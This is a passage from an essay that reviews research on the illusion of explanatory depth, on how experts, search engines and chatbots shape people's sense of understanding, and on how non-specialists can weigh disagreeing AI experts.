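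*Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) argues that people have only rough expectations about how the world works and rely on those who know more to fill in the rest. Gaviria and Corredor give the example of a person who feels able to explain climate change because they can say which natural disasters go with it, but who doesn't know how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. People may also mistake what experts know for their own knowledge, which is called the community-of-knowledge effect. *Overconfidence without Understanding* suggests that explanations from chatbots make this illusion of understanding worse.

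The evidence for some other causes is poor. Gaviria and Corredor's 2024 experiment, in which 255 students explained events from their country's history, did not reproduce their earlier finding that the illusion is larger for topics people feel they ought to know about. If that effect held generally, it would matter for AI, which many professionals now feel they ought to understand. Making the students hold other things in memory while they rated themselves also had no direct effect. Students who did badly on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

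### Power and education

Ministers and chief executives make many of the decisions about AI, so it would be worrying if power made the illusion much worse. Körner and colleagues had reason to expect this, because earlier studies had found that power makes people think more abstractly and that abstract thinking makes the illusion larger. They ran three studies with 607 people in total. In the first, some participants imagined choosing a flatmate for their large apartment, and others imagined applying urgently for a room in an unattractive one. Everyone then rated their understanding, wrote explanations and rated their understanding again.

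Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion of explanatory depth. Narcissism combined with power also had a small effect. Körner and colleagues re-examined earlier research on abstract thinking and found only weak evidence that it is linked to the illusion. Choosing an imaginary flatmate is very different from running a ministry, but the third study measured how powerful people generally felt, and it did not support the theory that power strengthens the illusion either. This evidence suggests that powerful people are prone to the illusion mainly because people in general are.

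Education does not reliably protect people either. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics, but overrated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. A computer science graduate, for example, might be realistic about how well they can explain birth control but overconfident about object-oriented programming. This is probably because graduates remember having understood something and do not notice how much they have forgotten.

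A little teaching can also lead people to overrate what they know. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* describes research in which psychology students claimed knowledge they did not have, and still did so two years later. In a related experiment, people who took one short online lesson about GPS were more likely than a control group to say they knew GPS terms that the researchers had made up. The researchers' first explanation is that people who learn the basics start to see themselves as experts. Short courses on AI could have the same effect, though this research did not test them.

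### Explaining one thing and doubting others

Failing to explain one thing can make people less confident that they understand other things. Meyers and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain a single item and then re-rate their understanding of it and of five others they had not explained. Ratings fell for the other five too, even when those items were unrelated to the one explained. Wilson criticises the design because participants gave all six new ratings on one page, which encouraged them to compare the items, and because the main analysis did not account for how much ratings varied from item to item.

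In Wilson's experiment, people explained six devices, then re-rated their understanding of those six and six others. Ratings fell more for the devices they had not explained, though Wilson had expected a smaller fall for those. Part of the change lasted a week and extended to devices that participants had not seen before.

This complicates the usual account, in which people lower their ratings because they have found a particular gap in their knowledge, since they cannot have found a gap in an explanation they never attempted. The Waterloo thesis argues for a model in which explaining has two effects. Its grading results fit that model, because the fall in ratings matched the quality of people's explanations only for the items they had explained. Explaining seems to show people what they don't know about one item and also to make them doubt their knowledge in general. That general doubt could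 help someone who is overconfident about everything, but it would also lower their confidence about things they do understand.

In two of the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, a control group copied out an explanation instead of writing their own. The group's ratings of their understanding also fell, though by less. Perhaps copying a full explanation is enough to show people how much there is to know.

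### Explaining a policy

Policies also have mechanisms. A carbon tax, for instance, is supposed to raise the price of some goods, which should change what people buy and then what companies produce. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked Americans for their views on several policies and how well they understood them, then had them explain step by step how a policy would bring about its effects. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding lower, and their views had moved towards the middle of a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People can have reasons for liking a policy without knowing how it would work, and when other participants listed their reasons instead, their ratings of their own understanding did not fall significantly.

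The drop in people's ratings of their own understanding has held up well. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports finding it again with a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. It is less certain that people's views also become less extreme, and the same paper reports that this effect has not replicated consistently. When Crawford and Ruscio repeated the original study with the same policies and procedures, participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding but kept the same views. However, Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, cites three other papers that did find the effect and thinks most of the evidence supports it.

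Steven Sloman and Marc-Lluís Vives proposed an explanation for the mixed results. Some people support a policy because of what they expect it to achieve, while others do so because it expresses a protected value, one they refuse to trade off against anything else, or because supporting it is part of belonging to a party. Discovering that they can't explain the policy's effects should weaken only the first kind of support. When Sloman and Vives tested this with four policies, explaining each policy lowered people's sense that they understood it. But it made their views less extreme only on cancelling student debt and capping the price of medicines, not on background checks for gun buyers or the conditions for US citizenship, where the researchers expected protected values to be at stake.

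With only two policies of each kind, the difference could be due to something else about guns and citizenship. The theory also has to explain why Crawford and Ruscio found no effect with the same policies for which Fernbach and colleagues had found one. Sloman and Vives suggest that views on those policies had hardened in the eight years between the studies. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation only after the replication had failed. A better test would first measure how far people treat a policy as non-negotiable, then use that to predict whose views will change after they try to explain it.

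More moderate views are not necessarily easier to change. The persuasion study was meant to show that people who had just failed to explain a policy would be more open to an argument about it. According to its title, the failure can instead hinder persuasion.

### Levy's objection

Fernbach, Sloman and their colleagues welcomed the fact that people's views became less extreme, but the philosopher Neil Levy thinks this is often bad. Hardly anyone could explain how vaccines work in enough detail to justify a vaccination programme, which would also require knowing how companies make and ship the vaccines and what else the money could buy. People who support vaccination are still usually justified, because they rely on the testimony of others who collectively understand these things. Levy makes a similar argument for relying on a party's policies, because parties have ways of gathering expert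 judgment and fitting it to their members' values.

If a person's belief properly rests on testimony, it never depended on their own understanding of the mechanism, so discovering that they understand the mechanism poorly is no reason to hold the belief less firmly. Levy says the discovery should lead people to rethink the grounds for their belief without becoming less confident in it. People who do become less confident lose knowledge through their humility. He blames this on individualism, the assumption that a responsible person must be able to assess the evidence personally, which is close to the ideal that Hardwig criticised.

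An example shows what Levy gets right and where his argument has limits. Suppose a woman starts with no view on whether a policy will work. Experts who are right 90% of the time on such questions tell her it will, which makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour. She also thinks she understands the mechanism well enough to be right 75% of the time on her own, and she counts this as separate evidence, with odds of 3 to 1. The combined odds are 27 to 1, or about 96%. When she fails to explain the policy, she realises that her own judgment was not evidence. She should go back to 90%, which is only slightly lower. If she drops to 50%, she is ignoring the experts' testimony as well as her own opinion.

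If the experts are right only 60% of the time, her starting confidence would be about 82%, and it should fall to 60% once she discounts her own judgment. When experts are unreliable, a person who feels sure must be getting much of that certainty from something other than the experts. If it comes from an illusion of understanding, losing the illusion should lower her confidence a lot.

Levy accepts that expert judgment is not reliable in every field. It works best where events quickly and clearly expose wrong predictions and where researchers can isolate causes. Outside such fields, he says, a loss of confidence might leave people better off. But he argues that people do not seem to distinguish between the two kinds of field, and lose confidence in both. He infers this from political polarisation, which is at least as strong on climate change and vaccines, where expert judgment is good, as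 on questions where it is poor. This evidence is indirect, because many things besides a failure to explain a mechanism cause polarisation.

Levy's objection also applies only to people who were relying on good testimony in the first place. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research by Light and colleagues in which people who were more opposed to a COVID-19 vaccine tended to say they understood better how it would work, but did worse on a test of scientific knowledge. Their sense of understanding may help them reject the experts, so finding out that they cannot explain the vaccine could make them more willing to defer. The 2020 experiment with economists' opinions by Meyers, Turpin and colleagues suggests that failing to explain something can lead people to accept experts' conclusions as well as to doubt them, and that it matters a great deal whether an expert view is available at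 that moment.

Levy's objection is stronger for some claims about AI than for others, as Hardwig's case for deferring was. Someone who accepts a tester's report that a model can write a working program should not doubt it merely because she cannot explain how a neural network works. She should treat a forecast that AGI will arrive in a certain year as tentative from the start, mainly because the forecasters have no proven record. Her inability to explain the technology matters only if she had been relying on her own understanding to judge the forecast.

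### Whether the illusion extends to AI

A few researchers have studied the illusion in people's understanding of AI systems. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) examined students' understanding of ChatGPT and whether changing it would discourage them from using the chatbot unethically. They concluded that working on students' understanding was not enough. Crawford and Ruscio similarly found that people's attitudes to policies did not follow how well they felt they understood them. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi and colleagues, 2022) examines a different error, the illusion of understanding human decisions better than algorithms' decisions.

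Other experiments compare how well people think they understand an AI system with how well they can predict what it will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI's decisions and then tried to predict its decisions. The researchers varied how often the explanations were correct. When all of them were correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When only 55% of the explanations were correct, participants' predictions were much worse, but 37% still said they understood. Across the experiment, self-rated understanding was only weakly correlated with accurate prediction (0.24 at most). *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a similar result from Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

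Participants in these studies did not have to write explanations, as they did in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. In one way the studies are better evidence, because they compare how well people think they understand a system with how well they perform, rather than relying on people to revise their self-assessments. But the systems in these studies usually make one narrow kind of decision, so the results may not apply to general chatbots or to beliefs about where AI is heading.

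No published experiment appears to have asked people to explain an AI policy or forecast and then measured their views again. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that people overrate their understanding of AI policy, since the effect appears consistently for other policies. For example, a rule might require companies to get a licence to train any model above a certain amount of computing power. To explain how the rule would prevent harm, a supporter would have to say how the regulator would learn about a training run, why computing power is a good guide to danger, and what would stop a company from training the model abroad. An opponent who says the rule would cripple the industry has just as much to explain. If Sloman and Vives are right, trying to explain a policy should moderate views on AI more than on gun control, because AI is not yet strongly polarised, but this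 is a guess based on a disputed result.

The illusion could be smaller for AI than for household devices. Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding higher for devices whose parts they could see, and a language model has no visible parts. People also often admit to knowing little about AI, as many local officials did in a survey by Hatz and colleagues. But chatbots are very easy to use, and if people confuse using a thing with understanding it, daily use could make them more confident without teaching them how chatbots work. The illusion is also harder to measure for AI. Rozenblit and Keil could give participants an expert's explanation of how a zipper works, but even the engineers who build large language models cannot yet explain step by step why a model gives a particular answer.

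## How access to experts and chatbots changes what people think they know

People may overrate their own understanding partly because they can draw on what others know. Someone who has never studied zippers, for example, knows that other people have and could look up how they work in a minute. The psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this idea in four online experiments, published in 2016, with nearly 700 people. They invented scientific discoveries, so that no participant could already know about them, and varied whether the text said that scientists understood the discovery.

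### Invented discoveries

Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) describes an experiment in which 69 people read about scientific discoveries, such as a rock that looked like calcite but glowed without a light source. Some participants read that the scientists who made the discovery fully understood how it worked, and others read that the scientists could not yet explain it. Neither version included an explanation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own understanding at an average of 2.42 when scientists understood the discovery and 1.79 when they did not, a difference known as the community-of-knowledge effect.

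The second experiment, with 106 people, added a version in which scientists understood the discovery but the government kept their explanation secret. Average ratings were 1.93 when the explanation was open, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when scientists had none. Sloman and Rabb concluded that the effect depends on having access to what others know. The averages are less clear-cut, since 1.77 is about halfway between the other two. A larger sample might have shown that secret knowledge has a small effect too.

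The third experiment, with 244 people, tested two other explanations. Participants might have been embarrassed to admit that they did not understand something that others did, or they might have rated how understandable the discovery was instead of how well they understood it. Sloman and Rabb therefore described some discoveries as easy to understand and others as hard. Embarrassment should matter less for hard discoveries, because there is little shame in failing to understand them, and people who were rating understandability should have rated the easy ones higher. But the easy discoveries were not rated higher, and reading that scientists understood a discovery raised ratings by about as much whether it was described as easy or hard.

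Participants might also have assumed that if scientists had "explained" a discovery, the text about it contained the explanation. In the fourth experiment, Sloman and Rabb shortened the descriptions and reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation. The effect remained, with averages of 2.10 and 1.90. The gap was a third as large as in the first experiment, so this misreading may have caused part of the original result. However, the gap had already shrunk to 0.30 in the second experiment, which had no such reminder.

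The effect is small, and all the ratings are close to the bottom of the scale, so hardly anyone thought they understood glowing rocks. The experiments show that other people's knowledge can slightly raise a person's sense of understanding even when that person has learned nothing.

### Replications

*You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025) repeated the experiment with 291 Americans, using humming stalactites from the original study and a new discovery, rocks that melt in water. It reports average understanding of 3.11 on a five-point scale when scientists understood the discovery and 2.70 when they did not. Participants' actual ratings averaged about 1.6, as low as in the original study. The reported averages are much higher because each participant read about two discoveries, one of which scientists understood, and the researchers reversed the scale for the second answer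 before analysing the results. Someone who answered 1.6 both times would therefore average (1.6 + 4.4) / 2, or 3. The gap between 3.11 and 2.70 is still evidence that the effect is real.

The texts credited the news to a local newspaper or an academic journal. The source made no difference to people's ratings overall, but the community-of-knowledge effect was larger with the newspaper, the opposite of what Jones and Haga had predicted. They suggest that readers may feel they belong to the same community as their local paper.

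Participants were also more likely to say they had received an explanation when the text said scientists had one. Jones and Haga take this as evidence that people had not misread the text, since anyone who mistook the description for an explanation should have done so in both versions. But only one version included the words "thoroughly explained", which could have persuaded some readers that the text explained the discovery. Sloman and Rabb's fourth experiment is better evidence because it warned people against this mistake.

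Jones and Haga wrongly say that nobody had tried to replicate the original findings before them. *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (Rabb, Han and Sloman, 2020) had already reported five experiments with 1,767 people on contentious policies, such as those on climate change. Learning that others understood a policy made people feel they understood it better, whatever their politics, and several attempts to remove the effect failed. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020) translated three of the original invented discoveries into Mandarin, added three invented economic phenomena and tested them on Chinese students. Jones and Haga's study is still valuable as a replication by a separate team, because Sloman co-wrote both earlier papers.

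The Chinese study also had a control condition that earlier work lacked, in which the text did not mention whether experts understood the phenomenon. Among the 213 students in the main analysis, ratings averaged 2.88 when experts understood, 2.60 when they did not and 2.78 in the control condition. The control ratings did not differ statistically significantly from those for phenomena that experts understood, though Fullerton and colleagues had expected them to match those for phenomena that experts did not understand. So the effect may come mostly from people losing confidence when they hear that experts do not understand something, rather than gaining it when they hear that experts do. The students answered faster than the researchers had hoped, which suggests that some were not reading carefully, and the result needs repeating with a larger sample.

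### An expert witness

Jones and Haga's other experiment tested the effect in a mock court hearing. In it, 396 Americans read about a forensic evaluator who had assessed a defendant's state of mind with "Cognitive Intent Imaging", an invented method. In one version, the evaluator understood the science behind the method and could explain it, but the text did not include the explanation. In the other, the evaluator did not understand the science. This time the researchers reported the ratings as participants gave them.

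| Experiment | Scale | Experts understand | Experts do not understand | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloman and Rabb, first | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.79 | 11% |
| Sloman and Rabb, second | 1 to 7 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 5% |
| Sloman and Rabb, fourth | 1 to 7 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 3% |
| Fullerton and colleagues, China | 1 to 7 | 2.88 | 2.60 | 5% |
| Jones and Haga, court | 1 to 5 | 2.07 | 1.52 | 14% |

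The court study had the largest gap in the table, about half a standard deviation. Participants also judged the evaluator more favorably when the evaluator claimed to understand the method. They rated that evaluator's trustworthiness at 30.7 out of 50, compared with 23.6 for the one who did not understand, and agreed with that evaluator's opinion more often. On average, they said the testimony deserved a weight of 47 out of 100 when the evaluator claimed to understand and 32 when the evaluator did not. It made no detectable difference whether the evaluator had one year of experience or more than fifteen.

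Jones and Haga reasonably worry that juries could give weight to bad science merely because a witness claims to understand it. But the experiment had no neutral version, so participants may have treated the evaluator who claimed to understand her method normally and rated the one who admitted she didn't lower. They would have had good reason to, because an evaluator who doesn't understand the method she used is an unusually poor witness. Jones and Haga themselves say that a real expert is unlikely to testify in this way.

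### Searching the internet

For most people, the nearest source of expert knowledge is a search engine. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who had searched online for answers to some questions thought they could explain unrelated things better than people who hadn't searched. The effect appeared even when the search turned up nothing, and it remained when the comparison group spent the same time reading the same content.

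To test whether these people were rating what they already knew or what they could find with a search engine, the researchers told participants that more brain activity went with better explanations. They then asked how active participants' brains would be while they answered the unrelated questions. People who had used the internet expected more activity, which suggests they thought the knowledge was in their heads.

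Later studies have mostly found similar results. In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, Ward (2021) found that people who used Google to answer general knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and overestimated how much they would know without the internet. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had people study for a quiz by either searching for information or receiving the same information directly. Across five experiments, the searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

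Some attempts to replicate these findings have failed. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation with nine experiments, may explain some of the disagreement. It argues that people infer what they know from cues, so the effect of a search depends on which cues it provides.

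Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found that people who searched online for explanations were more confident in their ability to explain things than people who only read the explanations. Other participants did not search, but saw a list of search results with short extracts from the pages before they read the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched. People seem to find the text familiar because they have already glimpsed it, and to mistake that familiarity for knowledge. If so, at least part of the increase in confidence from searching has little to do with other people's expertise.

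### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot gives the user a finished explanation instead of a list of pages, and it can answer follow-up questions. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) tested whether this makes people overrate their understanding more. The researchers put 102 university students into three groups and asked them four questions, such as how zippers work. One group asked a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned explanations the researchers had prepared. Another read the same explanations on a screen, without knowing where they came from, and the control group read nothing. All the students predicted how good an explanation they could give, then wrote one and rated it.

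On a seven-point scale, ratings fell most in the chatbot group: 0.54 points more than among students who read the same text directly, and 0.90 points more than in the control group. The chatbot users also gave shorter explanations than the direct readers, and the preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports that their explanations were less accurate.

Each group had only about 34 students. A larger fall could mean that the chatbot users were more overconfident to begin with, or that they wrote worse explanations and noticed. Unlike the readers, the chatbot users also asked for the explanations they were given and knew that an AI system had produced them. The experiment can't show which of these mattered.

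A larger undergraduate project from 2026 suggests the opposite effect on confidence. In it, 223 students and 290 online participants either used ChatGPT to find answers or just thought about the questions. The ChatGPT users were then less confident that they could explain the answers to new, unrelated questions. This is nearly the reverse of what Fisher, Goddu and Keil found for search engines. Perhaps a fluent answer makes people's own attempts look poor by comparison. Both results on chatbots could be right, however, because the project measured confidence about unrelated topics, while Aslanov and Felmer measured it about the topics the chatbot had explained.

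There is better evidence that people learn less from chatbots. Slashdot's *Study Finds LLM Users Have Weaker Understanding After Research* (2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 people read identical information about gardening, either as an AI summary or spread across imitation web pages. Those who used the web pages engaged with the material more deeply and remembered more of it. Since both groups read the same facts, errors or omissions in the summary don't explain the difference. People probably learn more when they have to put the information together themselves.

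Other studies test whether people know how well they have done a task with a chatbot's help. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that ChatGPT users at every skill level overestimated their performance, and that those who knew more about AI overestimated it by more. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, which seems to describe the same research, adds that participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most of them pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Participants were rating work they had done with the chatbot, so they may have overestimated it because they missed the chatbot's errors, not because they mistook its knowledge for their own.

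Explanations from AI can also help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested the reasons language models give for their answers. People who saw these reasons predicted more accurately, and with more confidence, how the model would answer altered versions of a question. Some of their added confidence was therefore justified, even though researchers doubt that such reasons faithfully describe what happens inside the model.

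### Confusion or access

Sloman and Rabb think people fail to separate their own knowledge from other people's. A kinder interpretation is that people use "understand" loosely, to include what they could easily find out, and that their answers are roughly correct. The writer who described Fisher's study for the British Psychological Society took a similar view. He said that looking up why golf balls have dimples had not made him feel like an authority on American food, but had reminded him that he could soon learn about it.

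The experiment with secret knowledge fits this second interpretation well, because nobody can look up a government secret. Sloman and Rabb can also explain the result, but they have to add that people confuse others' knowledge with their own only when they can access it. The low ratings also count against a strong version of their view. If people could not tell their own knowledge from the knowledge of scientists who fully understood a glowing rock, they should have rated their own understanding far higher than 2 out of 7.

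But access cannot explain all of these findings. Ward's participants overestimated how well they would do without the internet, which is a mistake however loosely one uses the word "understand". Jones and Haga asked people how well they could explain each phenomenon, and those ratings also rose when the experts understood it, though the question did not rule out looking things up first. Levy argues that people are implicitly aware of how much they rely on others but do not recognise it explicitly. That seems about right, because people mostly know that scientists understand more than they do, but still include some of what they could look up when they estimate what they know.

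Mistaking a source's knowledge for one's own does no harm as long as the source stays available. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of how well doctors judge their own competence, notes that a doctor who consults a reference website while assessing herself will get an accurate result if she can use the same website at work. Similarly, an official who understands a proposed AI law only with a chatbot open can safely write a briefing that way, but she may be unable to answer objections on the spot in a negotiation.

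### When the experts do not understand either

The two interpretations predict different responses when people learn that experts do not understand something. If people are reporting what they could find out, they should rate their understanding lower, but their estimate of how well they could explain the matter alone should not change, because it never depended on the experts. If they confuse expert knowledge with their own, that estimate should fall too. The published studies do not separate these cases, since none had people rate both what they could find out and what they could explain alone while varying whether experts understood the matter.

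A fall in that estimate would not settle the question either. People might reasonably infer that a topic is harder than they had assumed if experts don't understand it, and so rate their own understanding lower. This could explain the Chinese results even if people were not confusing experts' knowledge with their own.

AI is a real case of this kind because the developers of large language models cannot fully explain them, though many users may not know this. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes an "illusion of explanatory completeness", in which people accept that they do not fully understand something but believe that the best experts do. It gives ChatGPT as an example of a model that often predicts well but that almost everyone finds very hard to understand. A user who assumes that someone at the company knows why the chatbot gave a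 certain answer is wrong. If that assumption also makes her feel that she understands the chatbot a little better, she is relying on an explanation that nobody has.

Telling her what the developers say should correct the first mistake and perhaps the second, though the second correction would probably be small. In the Chinese study, learning that experts had no explanation lowered ratings by only 0.18 points compared with hearing nothing about the experts. Companies also keep much of what they do know about their models secret, which should weaken the effect too, but only for people who realise this.

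Developers can still measure how often a model succeeds at a task without explaining how it does so. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a similar case in aircraft design. Mathematical models of wings work well, though some of the scientists who build them admit that they cannot explain the models. Manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels. A passenger can trust a wing because of those tests without believing that anyone fully understands the airflow.

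The court experiment suggests that experts on AI may lose credibility by admitting how little they understand. Participants trusted the evaluator less when she did not understand her own method, and gave her testimony about a third less weight. That makes sense if a better witness could have explained the method. But when no expert can explain how a model reaches its answers, the admission is accurate, and listeners who trust experts less for making it will end up trusting people who overstate their understanding.

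## How a non-specialist can judge which AI experts to trust

The people in Jones and Haga's mock hearing had only one expert to judge, but anyone who follows AI hears several who contradict one another. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award for computing, who puts it below 1%. They cannot both be close to the right figure, but choosing between them seems to require the knowledge that a listener went to them for. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

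Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two experts disagree, has no opinion of her own that she trusts, and cannot become an expert in time. Unlike Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind, Goldman thought a novice may have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to use them to answer new questions; a reputation is not enough. He also allows a weaker definition, which covers someone who knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it but may still be wrong on the main question. On the question of when AGI will arrive, nobody can yet show that they meet more than the weaker definition.

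### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice can start by watching experts argue. Outsiders cannot check most of what experts tell each other, which Goldman calls esoteric, but they can see how each expert handles objections. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered, though a good performance can also come from practice. Goldman mentions well-coached witnesses and cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one.

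Agreement from other experts is also a reason to trust an expert, but only if they reached their views at least partly independently. If they adopted a guru's view, their agreement adds no further evidence for it.

Degrees, professional posts and other appraisals by experts show that established people in a field think someone has mastered its methods and accepted facts. They are therefore only good evidence of expertise if the field itself is reliable. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can build and study models, but earning one doesn't require correctly predicting when AGI will arrive.

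Experts' interests and biases are often the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman describes a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a good reason for caution, but it does not show which studies were wrong, since companies may mostly sponsor research on drugs they already expect to do well. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Researchers who compete for funding may get used to exaggerating their results to outsiders, and a novice will then hear the same exaggeration from everyone they ask.

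Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. He argued that a novice can sometimes check them without expert knowledge, because a claim that only experts can assess now may be easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such things right must know something that others don't, especially if there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands. Experts with good records can then vouch for their students and colleagues. But a novice can seldom find a proper record, and the record may cover a different kind of question. When thousands of people make predictions, a few will have impressive records by luck.

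Levy and Savulescu give a similar list, but they count journal articles and prizes as part of a track record. This makes sense for established science but can mislead when judging forecasters, because a prize-winning researcher may never have made a checkable prediction. Their list also includes intellectual honesty, such as declaring funding and admitting past errors, which an outsider can often verify.

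Some philosophers doubt that these methods work well enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them better-justified beliefs. Goldman called his own conclusion mixed. His tests are most useful when they all favour the same person, but they often favour different people in disputes about AI.

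### When experience produces real skill

An expert's track record on one kind of question is evidence about their judgement on another only if both require the same skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when experience gives people good judgement and when it only makes them confident. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, run through it in their heads and carry it out if it seems to work. Researchers in his tradition had also found nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests did. Kahneman, by contrast, had interviewed candidates for officer training as a young man in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained confident even after learning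 this.

The two men expected to disagree and mostly didn't. They concluded that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate, which is possible only if the task is predictable. A predictable environment can still involve chance. *Expertise* gives the example of poker, which has useful regularities because good play pays off in the long run, even though any hand can lose. Its example of an environment without them is the stock market, where prices should already reflect what the public knows.

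Building AI models meets these conditions fairly well. An engineer who changes how a model trains can often see within hours or days whether its error rate has fallen, and may do this hundreds of times. The environment is also regular, since performance has improved quite smoothly with more computing power and data. But the skill is narrow. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster. Despite their experience, they had presumably never seen how long the same task would have taken without the tools.

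Predicting next year's benchmark scores is harder, even though the results are numerical and arrive on time. A forecaster who does this every year gets ten results to learn from in a decade, while a chess player can get that many in a day. The feedback is also less clear than it looks, because many benchmarks stop being informative within two years, as the best models all come to score near the top, and some scores are misleading. For instance, Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. A forecaster can therefore get better at predicting scores without getting better at predicting what AI can do.

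Experts get much worse feedback on the social effects of AI. Levy and Savulescu point out that economists still disagree about income tax because a change in the rate is one small influence on a very complex system, and nobody can hold the other influences constant. AI's effects are hard to isolate for the same reason, and they may also be slow to appear. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began adopting electricity. One study found that AI had little effect on Danish jobs and pay by early 2024, but we would expect that result whether AI will never matter much to the economy or will matter enormously in the 2040s.

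Experts get no feedback on their hunches about AGI. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts who make judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, and have much the same biases. This is too sweeping for experts in general, since it doesn't fit the nurses, but it is a reasonable starting point for hunches about AGI.

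However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and some forecasts of AGI come from explicit models whose assumptions other people can examine. One influential model estimates when researchers will have as much computing power as a human brain. A reader can see what that forecast depends on, though Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the estimate of the brain's computing power can move the date by decades.

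### What full deference requires

Philosophers have a formal rule for deferring to an expert completely. If A is some claim and P is the listener's own probability, then for every value of x,

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

The vertical bar means "given that". If the listener learns only that the expert gives A a 70% chance, she should give it 70% too, and the same goes for any other probability. This requires her to think that the expert's figures need no correction, so she can't follow the rule if she thinks the expert exaggerates or if she knows something relevant that the expert doesn't.

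A non-specialist also cannot defer fully to each of two experts who disagree. If one says 70% and the other 20%, she can't believe both figures, and she can't plan to average them when she hears both experts while still adopting either expert's figure when she hears only that one. If she heard only the first expert say 70%, she would have to believe 70%, so she would have to expect the second to say 70% on average too. The same would have to hold with the experts swapped, and both conditions can be true only if she is certain that the experts will agree.

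Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) proposed a weaker standard in *Deference Done Better*. Its simplest version is

P(A | the expert's probability for A is at least x) ≥ x

Suppose a panel always answers either 70% or 30%, equally often, and a listener thinks it is too cautious. She thinks events it gives 70% happen 80% of the time, and events it gives 30% happen 20% of the time. The panel fails the strict rule, because on hearing 70% she should believe 80%. But it is still worth listening to, and it meets the weaker standard: when the panel gives an event at least 70%, so does she. Likewise, when the panel gives an event at most 30%, so does she.

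The full standard applies this demand to estimates of any quantity, not just to the probability of one claim. Dorst and colleagues proved that an expert meets the standard exactly when, for any decision, the listener expects to do at least as well by choosing according to the expert's probabilities as by picking any one option herself. The standard is weaker only for experts who are unsure of their own probabilities. The cautious panel can qualify because its members answer before they know its overall figure.

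An overconfident expert fails even this standard. If a listener thinks that events to which a company head gives a 90% chance happen only 60% of the time, she shouldn't let him decide for her, but she can still learn from his forecasts if she lowers his probabilities.

### Five forecasts of advanced AI

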